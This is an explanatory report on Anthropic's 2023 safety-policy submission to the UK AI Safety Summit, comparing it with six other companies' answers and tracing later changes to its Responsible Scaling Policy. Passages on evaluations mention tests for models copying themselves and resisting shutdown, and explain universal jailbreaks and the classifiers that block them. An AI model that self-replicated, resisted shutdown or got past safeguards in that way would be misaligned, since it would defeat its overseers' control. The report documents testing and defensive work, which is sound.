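# Anthropic's October 2023 safety policy submission for the UK AI Safety Summit

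## What the UK government asked the companies

Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) gives nine short answers about how Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude language models, manages the risks of its AI systems. Anthropic sent the answers to the UK government in a letter dated 5 October 2023 and later published them on its website. The government had requested them ahead of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Several other leading AI companies received the same request, and answering was voluntary.

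### The summit and frontier AI

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for the public, identified two kinds of risk as the summit's focus. The first was misuse, such as an attacker using AI to prepare a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, where an advanced system departs from the values and intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation mostly to domestic policy and other international bodies.

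The government expected these dangers to come mainly from frontier AI, its term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In autumn 2023 that mostly meant large language models, and the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* named the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition has no fixed threshold of size or skill, so which models count as frontier changes as the best models improve.

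The UK government's request to the companies fell under one of the summit's five objectives, which was to work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer.

### The request and its timeline

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened formal preparations for the summit in early September 2023. She made her request to the companies the same month, according to the UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the web page that accompanies the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), officials wrote that they had asked "several leading AI companies" to outline their safety policies across nine areas. The page lists seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

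The press release lists only six companies and omits Inflection, a start-up that was building a personal AI assistant. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called Inflection "a late addition to the list" in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, which he posted as So8res (2023). The public record does not show whether Donelan approached Inflection in September with the others or some weeks later.

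Donelan's letter evidently contained questions as well as headings, since Google DeepMind (2023) referred to "questions in your letter". Google DeepMind also counted "7 areas", although its answer covers all nine subjects and adds a section on AI for good. Some of its headings appear almost word for word in OpenAI's answer (2023). For example, both companies wrote about "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", where the government's published list has "preventing and monitoring model misuse". Most likely, the two companies took their headings from the September letter and officials reworded the list before publishing it. Anthropic's headings closely follow the published list, but Anthropic may simply have relabelled its answers when it put them online.

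On 19 September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a framework that ties a model's potential for harm to the safeguards it requires, so it had a finished document to cite by the time of the 5 October letter. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body to test AI models. The companies' answers came out the next day, together with the government's own paper on good practice, Emerging Processes. The summit opened on 1 November.

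### The nine areas

In Emerging Processes, the UK government divided the nine areas into 42 categories of practice, which give a fair idea of what a strong answer would contain.

Responsible capability scaling is a framework for managing risk as a company makes its models more capable. Under the practices officials listed, a company would decide in advance how much risk is too much, for example a model that significantly raises the risk of cyberattacks. It would then define that limit by test results specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. It would set safeguards for each threshold, assess the risk that remains with them in place, and prepare to pause training or reduce access if a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Because tests can miss a dangerous ability, officials also listed lower "buffer" thresholds,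 which prompt a company to act while it still has some margin. They also wanted the board to approve the policy and specific people to be accountable for the key decisions.

Model evaluations and red teaming are two ways to find out what a model can do. Evaluations are standard tests that give comparable measurements, while red teamers act as adversaries and try to make the model behave harmfully. The government asked companies to test for several dangers (help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, deception, and the model's ability to copy itself to other computers) at several points, from before training until after release. It also asked them to give independent evaluators enough time, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and access to versions without safety measures. Evaluators who see only the version with safety measures cannot tell what someone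 who steals the model or gets around those measures might be able to do with it.

Model reporting and information sharing covers what a company discloses and to whom. For the public, a company might publish a model card, which describes a model's purpose, limits, training data and test results. Governments would get much more information, and earlier. Before training begins, a company could tell them how much computing power it plans to use, describe the data, and explain why the training run does not pose an unacceptable risk. Officials also included reports of security and safety incidents and near-misses in this category.

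Two of the areas deal with weaknesses that outsiders could exploit. Security controls mainly protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A good answer might describe staff screening against insider theft, checks on suppliers, and a rehearsed plan for a break-in. A reporting structure for vulnerabilities lets outsiders tell the company about flaws such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its own safeguards. A company could describe a public reporting channel and its rules for who learns of a flaw and when. The government warned against copying the software industry's "bug bounties", which pay people for finding faults, without adjusting them. Unlike most software bugs, a fault in a model may have no known fix, and publicizing it would then mostly help attackers.

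Identifiers of AI-generated material help people tell whether AI made a text, picture or video. A company could describe research on watermarks that survive editing, or a database of its models' outputs that others can search. Officials conceded that users could get around every identifier then known, and that text was especially hard to mark.

Research on the risks of AI is the broadest area, covering topics from interpretability (understanding the inner workings of a model) to bias, privacy and fraud. A company should ideally show that it shares its results, gives outside researchers access, and builds defensive tools before releasing the system that makes them necessary.

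Measures to prevent and monitor misuse apply once customers can use a model. A company could filter requests and replies, restrict users who keep triggering the filters, verify the identity of customers who want riskier kinds of access, and practise withdrawing a model quickly. Most of these measures depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Officials acknowledged that developers who let anyone download the weights give up many of these safeguards.

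Finally, data input controls and audit cover the data used to train a model. A company could search its datasets for material on weapons manufacture or for private information, remove what it finds, and let outside auditors check the work. The government claimed only a modest benefit, because a model can sometimes infer facts that its developer left out of the data.

Soares thought most of these were "fine asks", but he strongly objected to the lack of independent risk assessments. Emerging Processes does include external evaluators and independent audits, but the company still chooses whom to admit and judges the total risk itself. Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the danger each company poses, because he cared about how companies behave, not "what written-up answers companies provide to governments". He also objected to the wording on research, arguing that to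 "identify and address" emerging risks assumes developers can fix each problem as it appears. He expected the whole current approach to AI to prove unsafe at higher levels of capability.

### The status of Emerging Processes

The UK government offered Emerging Processes as "a companion for readers" of the seven companies' policies, giving them a common list for comparison, and as a point of reference for the companies themselves. Its contributors included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alignment Research Center and RAND. Frontier companies already used some of the practices, while others were still ideas in universities and civil society. Officials warned that a few might prove infeasible or even undesirable.

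The government stated that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that nobody should read the paper as policy that companies must enact. It said companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. This is a little hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which the government also described as a guide to "what good policy might look like". People are likely to score companies against a public list of good practices, and reviewers in Cambridge promptly did so, using all 42 categories. But the government had called the list a "potential menu", so a company with a low score had broken no rule by passing over some of the items.

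It is unclear whether the companies saw a draft of Emerging Processes before they answered. Officials wrote in the acknowledgements that they had shared the document with the companies "ahead of publication", but gave no date. Anthropic's letter is 22 days older than the published paper. A draft could have shaped its answers if it arrived in September, but not if it arrived in mid-October. On 9 November, a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament presented the companies' policies as a response to Emerging Processes, which can be true of Anthropic's only if the company worked from a draft.

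### The White House commitments of July 2023

Much of the list was familiar to the companies. On 21 July 2023 the same seven, with Google in place of Google DeepMind, had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the UK among the countries the administration consulted and says it wanted the commitments to support the British summit.

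The full text of the White House commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight, and seven of them reappear in six of the UK's nine areas. Red teaming, protection of model weights, outside reports of vulnerabilities, identifiers for AI-generated content and research on risks each match one commitment. Model reporting and information sharing combines two. The eighth, a promise to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, is not among the nine areas, though it probably explains why Google DeepMind added a section on AI for good. OpenAI presented its whole answer as a report on its progress on the commitments since July.

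The UK government added the other three areas, which were responsible capability scaling, misuse, and training data. Responsible capability scaling was the largest addition. In July the companies had promised to test powerful new models for dangerous abilities, but they had not promised to say in advance which results would make them stop.

The July commitments were promises about future conduct, which the companies intended to keep until regulation on the same issues came into force. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any then released. Donelan instead asked the companies to describe their policies, and a company that had no policy yet could say so.

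### What the summit agreed on testing

Written policies leave each company to judge its own safety, and governments took up that problem on the second day of the summit. Sunak argued that AI companies should not "mark their own homework", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Ten countries, the European Union and ten company participants, including Anthropic, joined a plan to test the next generation of models. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but did not join the testing plan.

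Two UK government documents differ on how much countries and companies agreed to. According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they agreed on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before their release. The text of the agreement, *Safety Testing* (2023), commits governments to less. In it, they "recognise their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release, and "plan" to invest in their own testing capacity. The agreement does not oblige companies to hand over models or wait for test results, and Axios described it as non-binding. Several summit participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, which the chair recorded as a matter for later meetings.

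AISI was the organisation behind the plan, and its first task was to have its evaluations ready for the models due in 2024. Three days after the summit, Anthropic reported in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) that the institute's staff had already been testing models privately, including Anthropic's. The company also said it hoped its RSP could serve as a prototype for regulation, though "not as an alternative to regulation".

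Cooperation has remained voluntary. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a wider research agreement between Google DeepMind and the institute, which had changed its name that February. By contrast, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

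## What Anthropic answered in the nine areas

Most of Anthropic's nine answers describe work it had already done or refer the reader to other documents. The main exception is the answer on responsible capability scaling, where Anthropic committed to hold back its own models under certain conditions.

### The scaling answer

Under *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic summarised the RSP it had published 16 days before the letter. It considered the most notable part to be its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable by any means, including better algorithms as well as more computing power.

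The RSP covered only catastrophic risks, where a model could directly cause large-scale devastation. That might happen because someone misuses the model, for example terrorists building a biological weapon, or because the model acts on its own against its designers' intentions. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological material. The higher the level, the stricter the safeguards:

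- **ASL-1** systems pose no meaningful catastrophic risk. Anthropic's examples were language models from 2018 and a system that only plays chess.
- **ASL-2** systems show early signs of dangerous abilities. They might give instructions for building a bioweapon, but the instructions are too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine finds.
- **ASL-3** systems substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or can act autonomously at a low level.
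- **ASL-4** and higher had no definition yet, because Anthropic considered them too far from present systems.

Anthropic wrote that Claude and the other language models of the day "appear to be ASL-2".

If Anthropic finds that its next model would be ASL-3 and the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, it stops training more powerful models and works on the safeguards, using its best ASL-2 models as tools. Scaling can resume when the safeguards are ready, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to solve the safety problem quickly. Competitors would have the same reason if they adopted the rule, and Anthropic hoped this would create a "race to the top".

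Anthropic did not specify in its answer which test results would move a model to ASL-3 or who would decide. A phrase like "substantially increase" leaves a lot to judgement and is less precise than the government wanted. The full RSP was more specific, with tests fixed in advance and a safety margin for further scaling, but Anthropic loosened both a year later.

### From ASL-2 to ASL-3

Anthropic first revised the RSP in October 2024. The revision redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards rather than a type of model. It also replaced the fixed tests with a general requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. Low-level autonomy, one of the two ways to reach ASL-3 in the submission, now led only to further evaluation. In notes published with the revision, Anthropic admitted some shortfalls in the first year. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations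 three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic first applied the higher level in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as a precaution. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

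The new safeguards limited misuse and protected the model's weights. Classifiers (separate language models) checked requests and replies in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them mainly at "universal" jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because someone making a weapon would need repeated help over a long period. To protect the weights, Anthropic required two people to authorise access and limited how much data could leave its systems.

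The 2023 scheme worked roughly as Anthropic had described. The safeguards were ready in time, and nothing had to stop. But it was a fairly mild test, since Anthropic later wrote that it had managed ASL-3 "at reasonable costs".

### What remains of the pause commitment

When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it removed the general form of the commitment it had described to the UK government.

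Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower studies were also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the RSP.

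The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In 2023, Anthropic told the UK government that it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good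 as theirs.

Both promises set a high threshold for "highly capable", which means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Neither promise covers a model that helps people make biological weapons but falls short of that threshold. For all other cases, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing". In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause, which adds little because any company is free to do so.

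Anthropic now uses ASLs mainly as names for safeguards already in place. It plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it never defined ASL-4 in detail and now considers fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. Instead, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports every three to six months in which it gives its reasons for continuing development.

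GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, also reads the original policy as a commitment to pause. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his AI newsletter, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the RSP a living document, and it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it did not train past a limit that was still in force. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as that time approached.

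The change is also in some tension with the race to the top. In 2023 Anthropic expected its restraint to lead competitors to raise their safety standards. In its 2026 policy, it warns that if one developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Both effects could be real. Anthropic credits the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, but a competitor gives up much less by copying a framework than by matching a pause.

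Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still defends the idea of a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that it works better for the leading company, and that this company's lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers the "top" inadequate.

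In the same essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic may extend it in January if progress is too slow.

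This is very close to what the 2023 answer described, except that Anthropic presented it as a voluntary step. Amodei wants a law to make such decisions compulsory. His proposal, quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", more or less extending the old pause commitment to every company.

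### Testing and model cards

Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* is mostly a list of past work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had tested Anthropic's systems for dangerous abilities such as gathering resources, copying themselves and resisting shutdown. Stanford University's HELM project, which compares language models on standard tests, had evaluated them too. Anthropic had also hired an unnamed contractor to look for misuse relevant to national security. Anthropic gave no results from any of these tests and did not promise outside testing of future models.

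Anthropic later gave government testers much more than the answer had offered. From 2024, AISI tested Claude models before their release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave AISI and its American counterpart model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents on the safeguards and live classifier scores.

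But this access depended on Anthropic's consent. In September 2026, the company reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The UK Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Neither side said whether AISI would get the model later, and it is unclear whether AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2.

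The same month, Amodei (2026) made a more demanding commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic would have outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He named METR, the organisation that grew out of ARC's testing team, as an example. Such evaluators had started work by November. They can examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished models, though Anthropic still chooses whom to admit.

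Anthropic's most easily checked promise is in *Model reporting and information sharing*, where it committed to publishing model cards "as part of all future model releases". In July 2026 Anthropic said on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, that it publishes a model card, system card or addendum with each new model family. This is close to the original promise, though slightly looser than a full card for every model. The 2023 answer did not cover what Anthropic would tell governments.

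### Security and vulnerabilities

Anthropic's answer on *Security controls including securing model weights* is three short paragraphs long. Anthropic wrote that it had consistently argued for stronger cybersecurity and hoped to advance public discussion, then referred readers to a blog post for its practices. It did not name any measures for protecting model weights in the answer itself.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a more specific, non-binding list of planned ASL-3 security measures. They included granting only temporary access to weights, with several people's approval, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. ASL-3 security aimed to stop most attackers but not the most capable states, and in May 2025 Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders from its scope. Anthropic argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from stolen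 weights. Amodei nevertheless gave the security of model weights as one of the two main reasons for the delay in November 2026.

Anthropic's answer on vulnerabilities is mainly about how AI companies could warn one another. *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes a "responsible disclosure process" modelled on cybersecurity, where firms, governments and researchers confidentially share information about software flaws so that developers can fix them. Anthropic was piloting the process with other labs, which it did not name. It promised only to experiment and share what it learned, which is hard for an outsider to check. The answer describes no way for outsiders to report flaws to Anthropic.

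Anthropic has since set up several reporting channels, including a public form, bug bounties and an email address for reporting jailbreaks. Its 2025 bounty for universal jailbreaks fits the government's warning against copying ordinary bug bounties. Researchers applied for an invitation, and Anthropic measured their success with a set of test questions related to biological weapons. It also aimed to strengthen its classifiers against each new jailbreak within days or weeks.

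### Watermarks for text

Claude produced only text in 2023, and text is the hardest material to mark as AI-generated. Anthropic wrote in *Identifiers of AI-generated material* that watermarks might work for text in some contexts but were "possibly intractable" below a certain length. It asked governments, companies, universities and civil society to agree on standards first, and did not promise a watermark of its own.

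Anthropic also wrote that it generally deleted user data after 30 days for its API service, through which other companies build on Claude, and after 90 days for its consumer products. These limits would make it hard to keep a searchable database of outputs, one of the options in Emerging Processes.

Anthropic eventually adopted text watermarking in response to European law. It signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content and, in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, committed to watermarking text from every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. The watermark applies worldwide, and Anthropic has extended it to many older models. It is invisible to readers, remains in copied text and may survive some editing.

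Anthropic's doubts about short text have held up. It warns that a very short passage may not contain enough signal to detect reliably, and that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove the mark. Detecting the mark does not prove that Claude wrote the text, since people use Claude to proofread and translate their own work. For now, only selected groups, such as regulators, the media and researchers, can use the detector.

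### Research, misuse and training data

Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a programme that had given selected safety and social researchers access to Claude since 2022, before Claude went on sale. Anthropic named six teams working on the risks: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. A former UK government official was also starting a team to test for severe threats. The answer gives no staff numbers, budgets or goals, so it is hard to tell how much priority this research had. The November 2026 announcement was more informative. According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

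On misuse, Anthropic described a system already in use, in which classifiers flagged prompts that broke its rules and the company could block a reply or remove a user who kept breaking them. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* adds that people reviewed difficult cases and regularly checked the classifiers' decisions. The company also shared information with governments or other labs about sufficiently serious violations on other platforms. The account contains no figures for how many users Anthropic removed or how often the classifiers made mistakes. The ASL-3 safeguards of 2025 went further by checking Claude's replies as they appeared, with exemptions for vetted organisations whose legitimate work needed them.

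The ninth answer was about data input controls and audit. The Cambridge reviewers judged that Anthropic had misread the question, which was about checking training data for harmful material. On its Transparency Hub in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its web crawler identifies itself and follows websites' instructions not to crawl them, and that customers can opt out of having their data used for training. Anthropic also settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

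## How the other companies' answers compared

Of the seven companies, only Anthropic told the UK government under what conditions it would stop training more capable models. Several of the others wrote more than Anthropic about security, test results and training data.

### Inflection, and the form of the answers

Six companies published their answers on 27 October 2023. Inflection (2023), which covers all nine areas, followed on 30 October, according to an online archive, two days before the summit. Officials evidently added it to the UK government's list later, since the page is still dated 27 October. Inflection joined the summit session on safety testing on 2 November.

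The companies' answers differed in length and format. Google DeepMind wrote roughly 12,000 words, about five times as many as Inflection, but much of its text is about the benefits of AI for science, energy and education. Microsoft sent a 24-page document with 77 footnotes, and Anthropic put its nine short answers on separate web pages. Meta (2023) repeated the same passage praising the White House commitments in four of its nine answers.

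Amazon (2023) printed the government's question above each of its replies, which shows what Michelle Donelan asked. Her questions were more specific than the published list of nine areas. On misuse, for example, she asked how quickly each company responds to problems and how it measures whether its monitoring works. None of the six other companies gave a response time or a measure of effectiveness.

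### Scaling policies in October 2023

Donelan asked the companies for "any draft or enacted policy documents" on responsible capability scaling, including the conditions under which they would "consider it unsafe to continue AI deployment" or development. Anthropic could cite its RSP, but no other company had an equivalent document.

OpenAI's answer was closest to Anthropic's. OpenAI was preparing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which would set out tests for dangerous capabilities, protective measures and rules about who makes decisions. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a new team under Aleksander Madry would write the policy and track four kinds of risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy and adapt themselves. The archived copy of OpenAI's answer uses the policy's later name, the Preparedness Framework,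 so the company apparently edited the page after the summit.

In that copy, OpenAI says it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because models can become much more capable without becoming much larger, for instance through better algorithms. Anthropic's definition of scaling already included better algorithms, so the disagreement is mostly about wording.

OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board. It reviewed models above an undisclosed capability threshold before either company released them, and GPT-4 was the first to qualify. The board had no say in whether OpenAI should train a model, which is the decision Anthropic's pause commitment was mainly about.

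Microsoft otherwise referred the government to OpenAI's unfinished policy and asked officials to read the two companies' answers together. This was reasonable for models OpenAI trained, but Microsoft did not explain what it would do with a frontier model of its own. It also supported an internationally coordinated licensing system in which regulators would oversee the development and release of highly capable models.

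Google DeepMind described a framework it was "exploring". Before training a model, the company would place it in a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving some margin for error. During training, staff would check that the model was not much more capable than predicted. After training, they would apply the safeguards for its category, which only an expert committee could relax. For the riskier categories, the safeguards might include strict information security and a way to withdraw the model after release. The framework's structure was fairly similar to that of Anthropic's ASLs, but Google DeepMind had not defined the categories or committed to using them. The company thought current models were unlikely to need such measures.

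Amazon compared its Titan language models with a baseline, such as what a malicious person could do with internet access alone, and concluded that Titan added no safety risk. It did not say what it would do if a later model did add risk, and argued instead that researchers first needed to agree on what a "capability" is and how capabilities relate to risk. Those are real difficulties, and Anthropic later ran into similar ones with its own thresholds, but it had at least set a provisional rule that outsiders could criticise.

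Meta's answer on scaling contains no thresholds. It describes the company's record on responsible AI and refers to the White House commitments, which did not require thresholds either. Inflection promised to increase the size of its models in steps and check their safety at each step. Its safety team could block a launch, but the standards Inflection listed were mostly about harmful, hateful or explicit replies. The company named no result that would stop training.

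### Test results

Companies need tests to tell whether a model has reached a threshold, and OpenAI told the government more about its testing than Anthropic did. Its red teamers researched weapons-related questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own to let someone acquire such weapons, but that the model made obscure public information easier to find and understand. Cybersecurity experts found GPT-4 poor at exploiting software flaws, though it could write convincing fraudulent messages when given background on the target. ARC, which had also tested Anthropic's models, found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources.

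Meta had tested whether Llama 2, its main language model, could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It described the findings as "marginal" and gave no details in the answer. Google DeepMind was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities, and the tests it ran on its released language models mostly covered content safety and fairness.

### Security, misuse and open weights

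Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft named some of its protections for model weights. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and applies stricter controls to highly capable models. Amazon said that engineers cannot add code until a colleague has inspected it, and that a team of former law enforcement staff investigates insiders. Inflection declined to list all its measures for security reasons. That is a fair reason, and it may also explain some of Anthropic's brevity, but Microsoft and Amazon showed that a company can describe a type of control without helping an attacker much.

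The companies differed most on who should have the weights. OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft and let everyone else use the models through its own service. Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download under a licence that bans certain uses. It promised to protect its unreleased weights in much the same way as the other companies, by limiting access to staff who need it, using a secure computing environment, and running a programme to detect insider threats.

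Meta argued for openness in its section on vulnerabilities. It said that thousands of outside contributors can find risks in a model and work on fixes faster than one company can, and that collaborating with many kinds of people helps ensure that models behave as society expects. It had released more than a thousand models and frameworks over the previous decade. Meta also accepted that "not every model or technology is appropriate" for open release, but did not explain how it would decide.

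This argument is strong on outside evaluation. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model and examine it without its safety measures, and they don't need the company's permission. The government wanted outside evaluators to have this kind of access. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, used Llama 2 to test a set of risk-management standards. The argument is weaker on fixing the problems people find. Meta can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded, and a malicious user has no reason to update.

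In the section on misuse, Meta wrote only "See response above", referring to its answer on vulnerabilities. That answer listed ways to report dangerous outputs and violations of the licence, so Meta depended largely on other people to notice misuse of Llama 2. Cloud companies can block some misuse. Microsoft had turned on its content filter by default for copies of Llama 2 running on its platform, but the filter doesn't apply when someone runs the model on a private computer.

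The companies that ran models for customers also differed on how closely to monitor their use. Amazon used automated filters on Bedrock, its service for renting models, including Claude. It did not store customers' prompts or the models' replies, and no person reviewed them. Microsoft kept both for up to 30 days to detect repeated abuse, unless it had approved a customer to opt out. Inflection had staff on call at all hours and "tripwire" systems to alert them to suspicious behaviour. Anthropic had people review difficult cases, an approach closer to Inflection's. Amazon's approach protects customers' privacy better, but probably makes patterns of misuse harder to investigate later.

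The other companies' answers add some detail to Anthropic's about warnings between companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all described a disclosure process run through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies had launched that July. This is almost certainly the process that Anthropic was piloting. OpenAI wrote that it had started the working group on disclosure, which would first cover weapons, self-replication, deception and manipulation.

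### Training data

Google DeepMind gave the clearest account of how a dataset gets into a model. A team that wants to use a dataset for research, including the training of frontier models, submits a request to a dedicated data team. Research, ethics, security, commercial and legal staff then help review where the data came from, what it contains and what its licence allows. The reviewers may require changes, such as filtering the data to comply with the law. If they approve the request, the data team stores and catalogues the dataset and controls who can use it. Staff document the review and any changes.

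Anthropic apparently offered nothing comparable. Inflection described a simpler procedure, in which its lawyers and chief executive reviewed all training data. OpenAI listed some of the material it filters out, including hate speech, adult content and websites that mainly collect personal information. Meta ran each Llama 2 dataset through a privacy review, and disclosed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts to train the models behind other AI features. Microsoft wrote mostly about copyright and customers' data.

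None of these companies mentioned searching its data for material on weapons, which was one of the practices in Emerging Processes. The wording of the question may partly explain this. Donelan's letter, as Amazon reprinted it, raised "concerns of privacy, copyright, and bias, among others", so companies that wrote about privacy and copyright were answering the question they had received. The letter did not mention dangerous capabilities, which the government put first only in the list it published on 27 October.

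### How the other companies caught up on scaling

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, less than two months after its answer. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would rate each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower. It would also stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical, which was OpenAI's first public rule for stopping development.

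Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The risk categories the company had been exploring became "Critical Capability Levels". A model that reaches one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

Later that month, the UK and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable". The companies would stop developing any model that breached those thresholds, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google just promised to halt AI development*. The commitments were still voluntary, but the companies had now promised to do what Donelan had asked about, with the Paris summit of February 2025 as the deadline.

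Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks that month. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted a rush of frameworks as companies tried to "look like they're meeting" the commitments in time. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) no longer depended on OpenAI's policy and set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. Amazon's framework had conditions for halting release but not development, so by METR's count it fell short of the Seoul promise to stop development. Inflection had no policy on the list. Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

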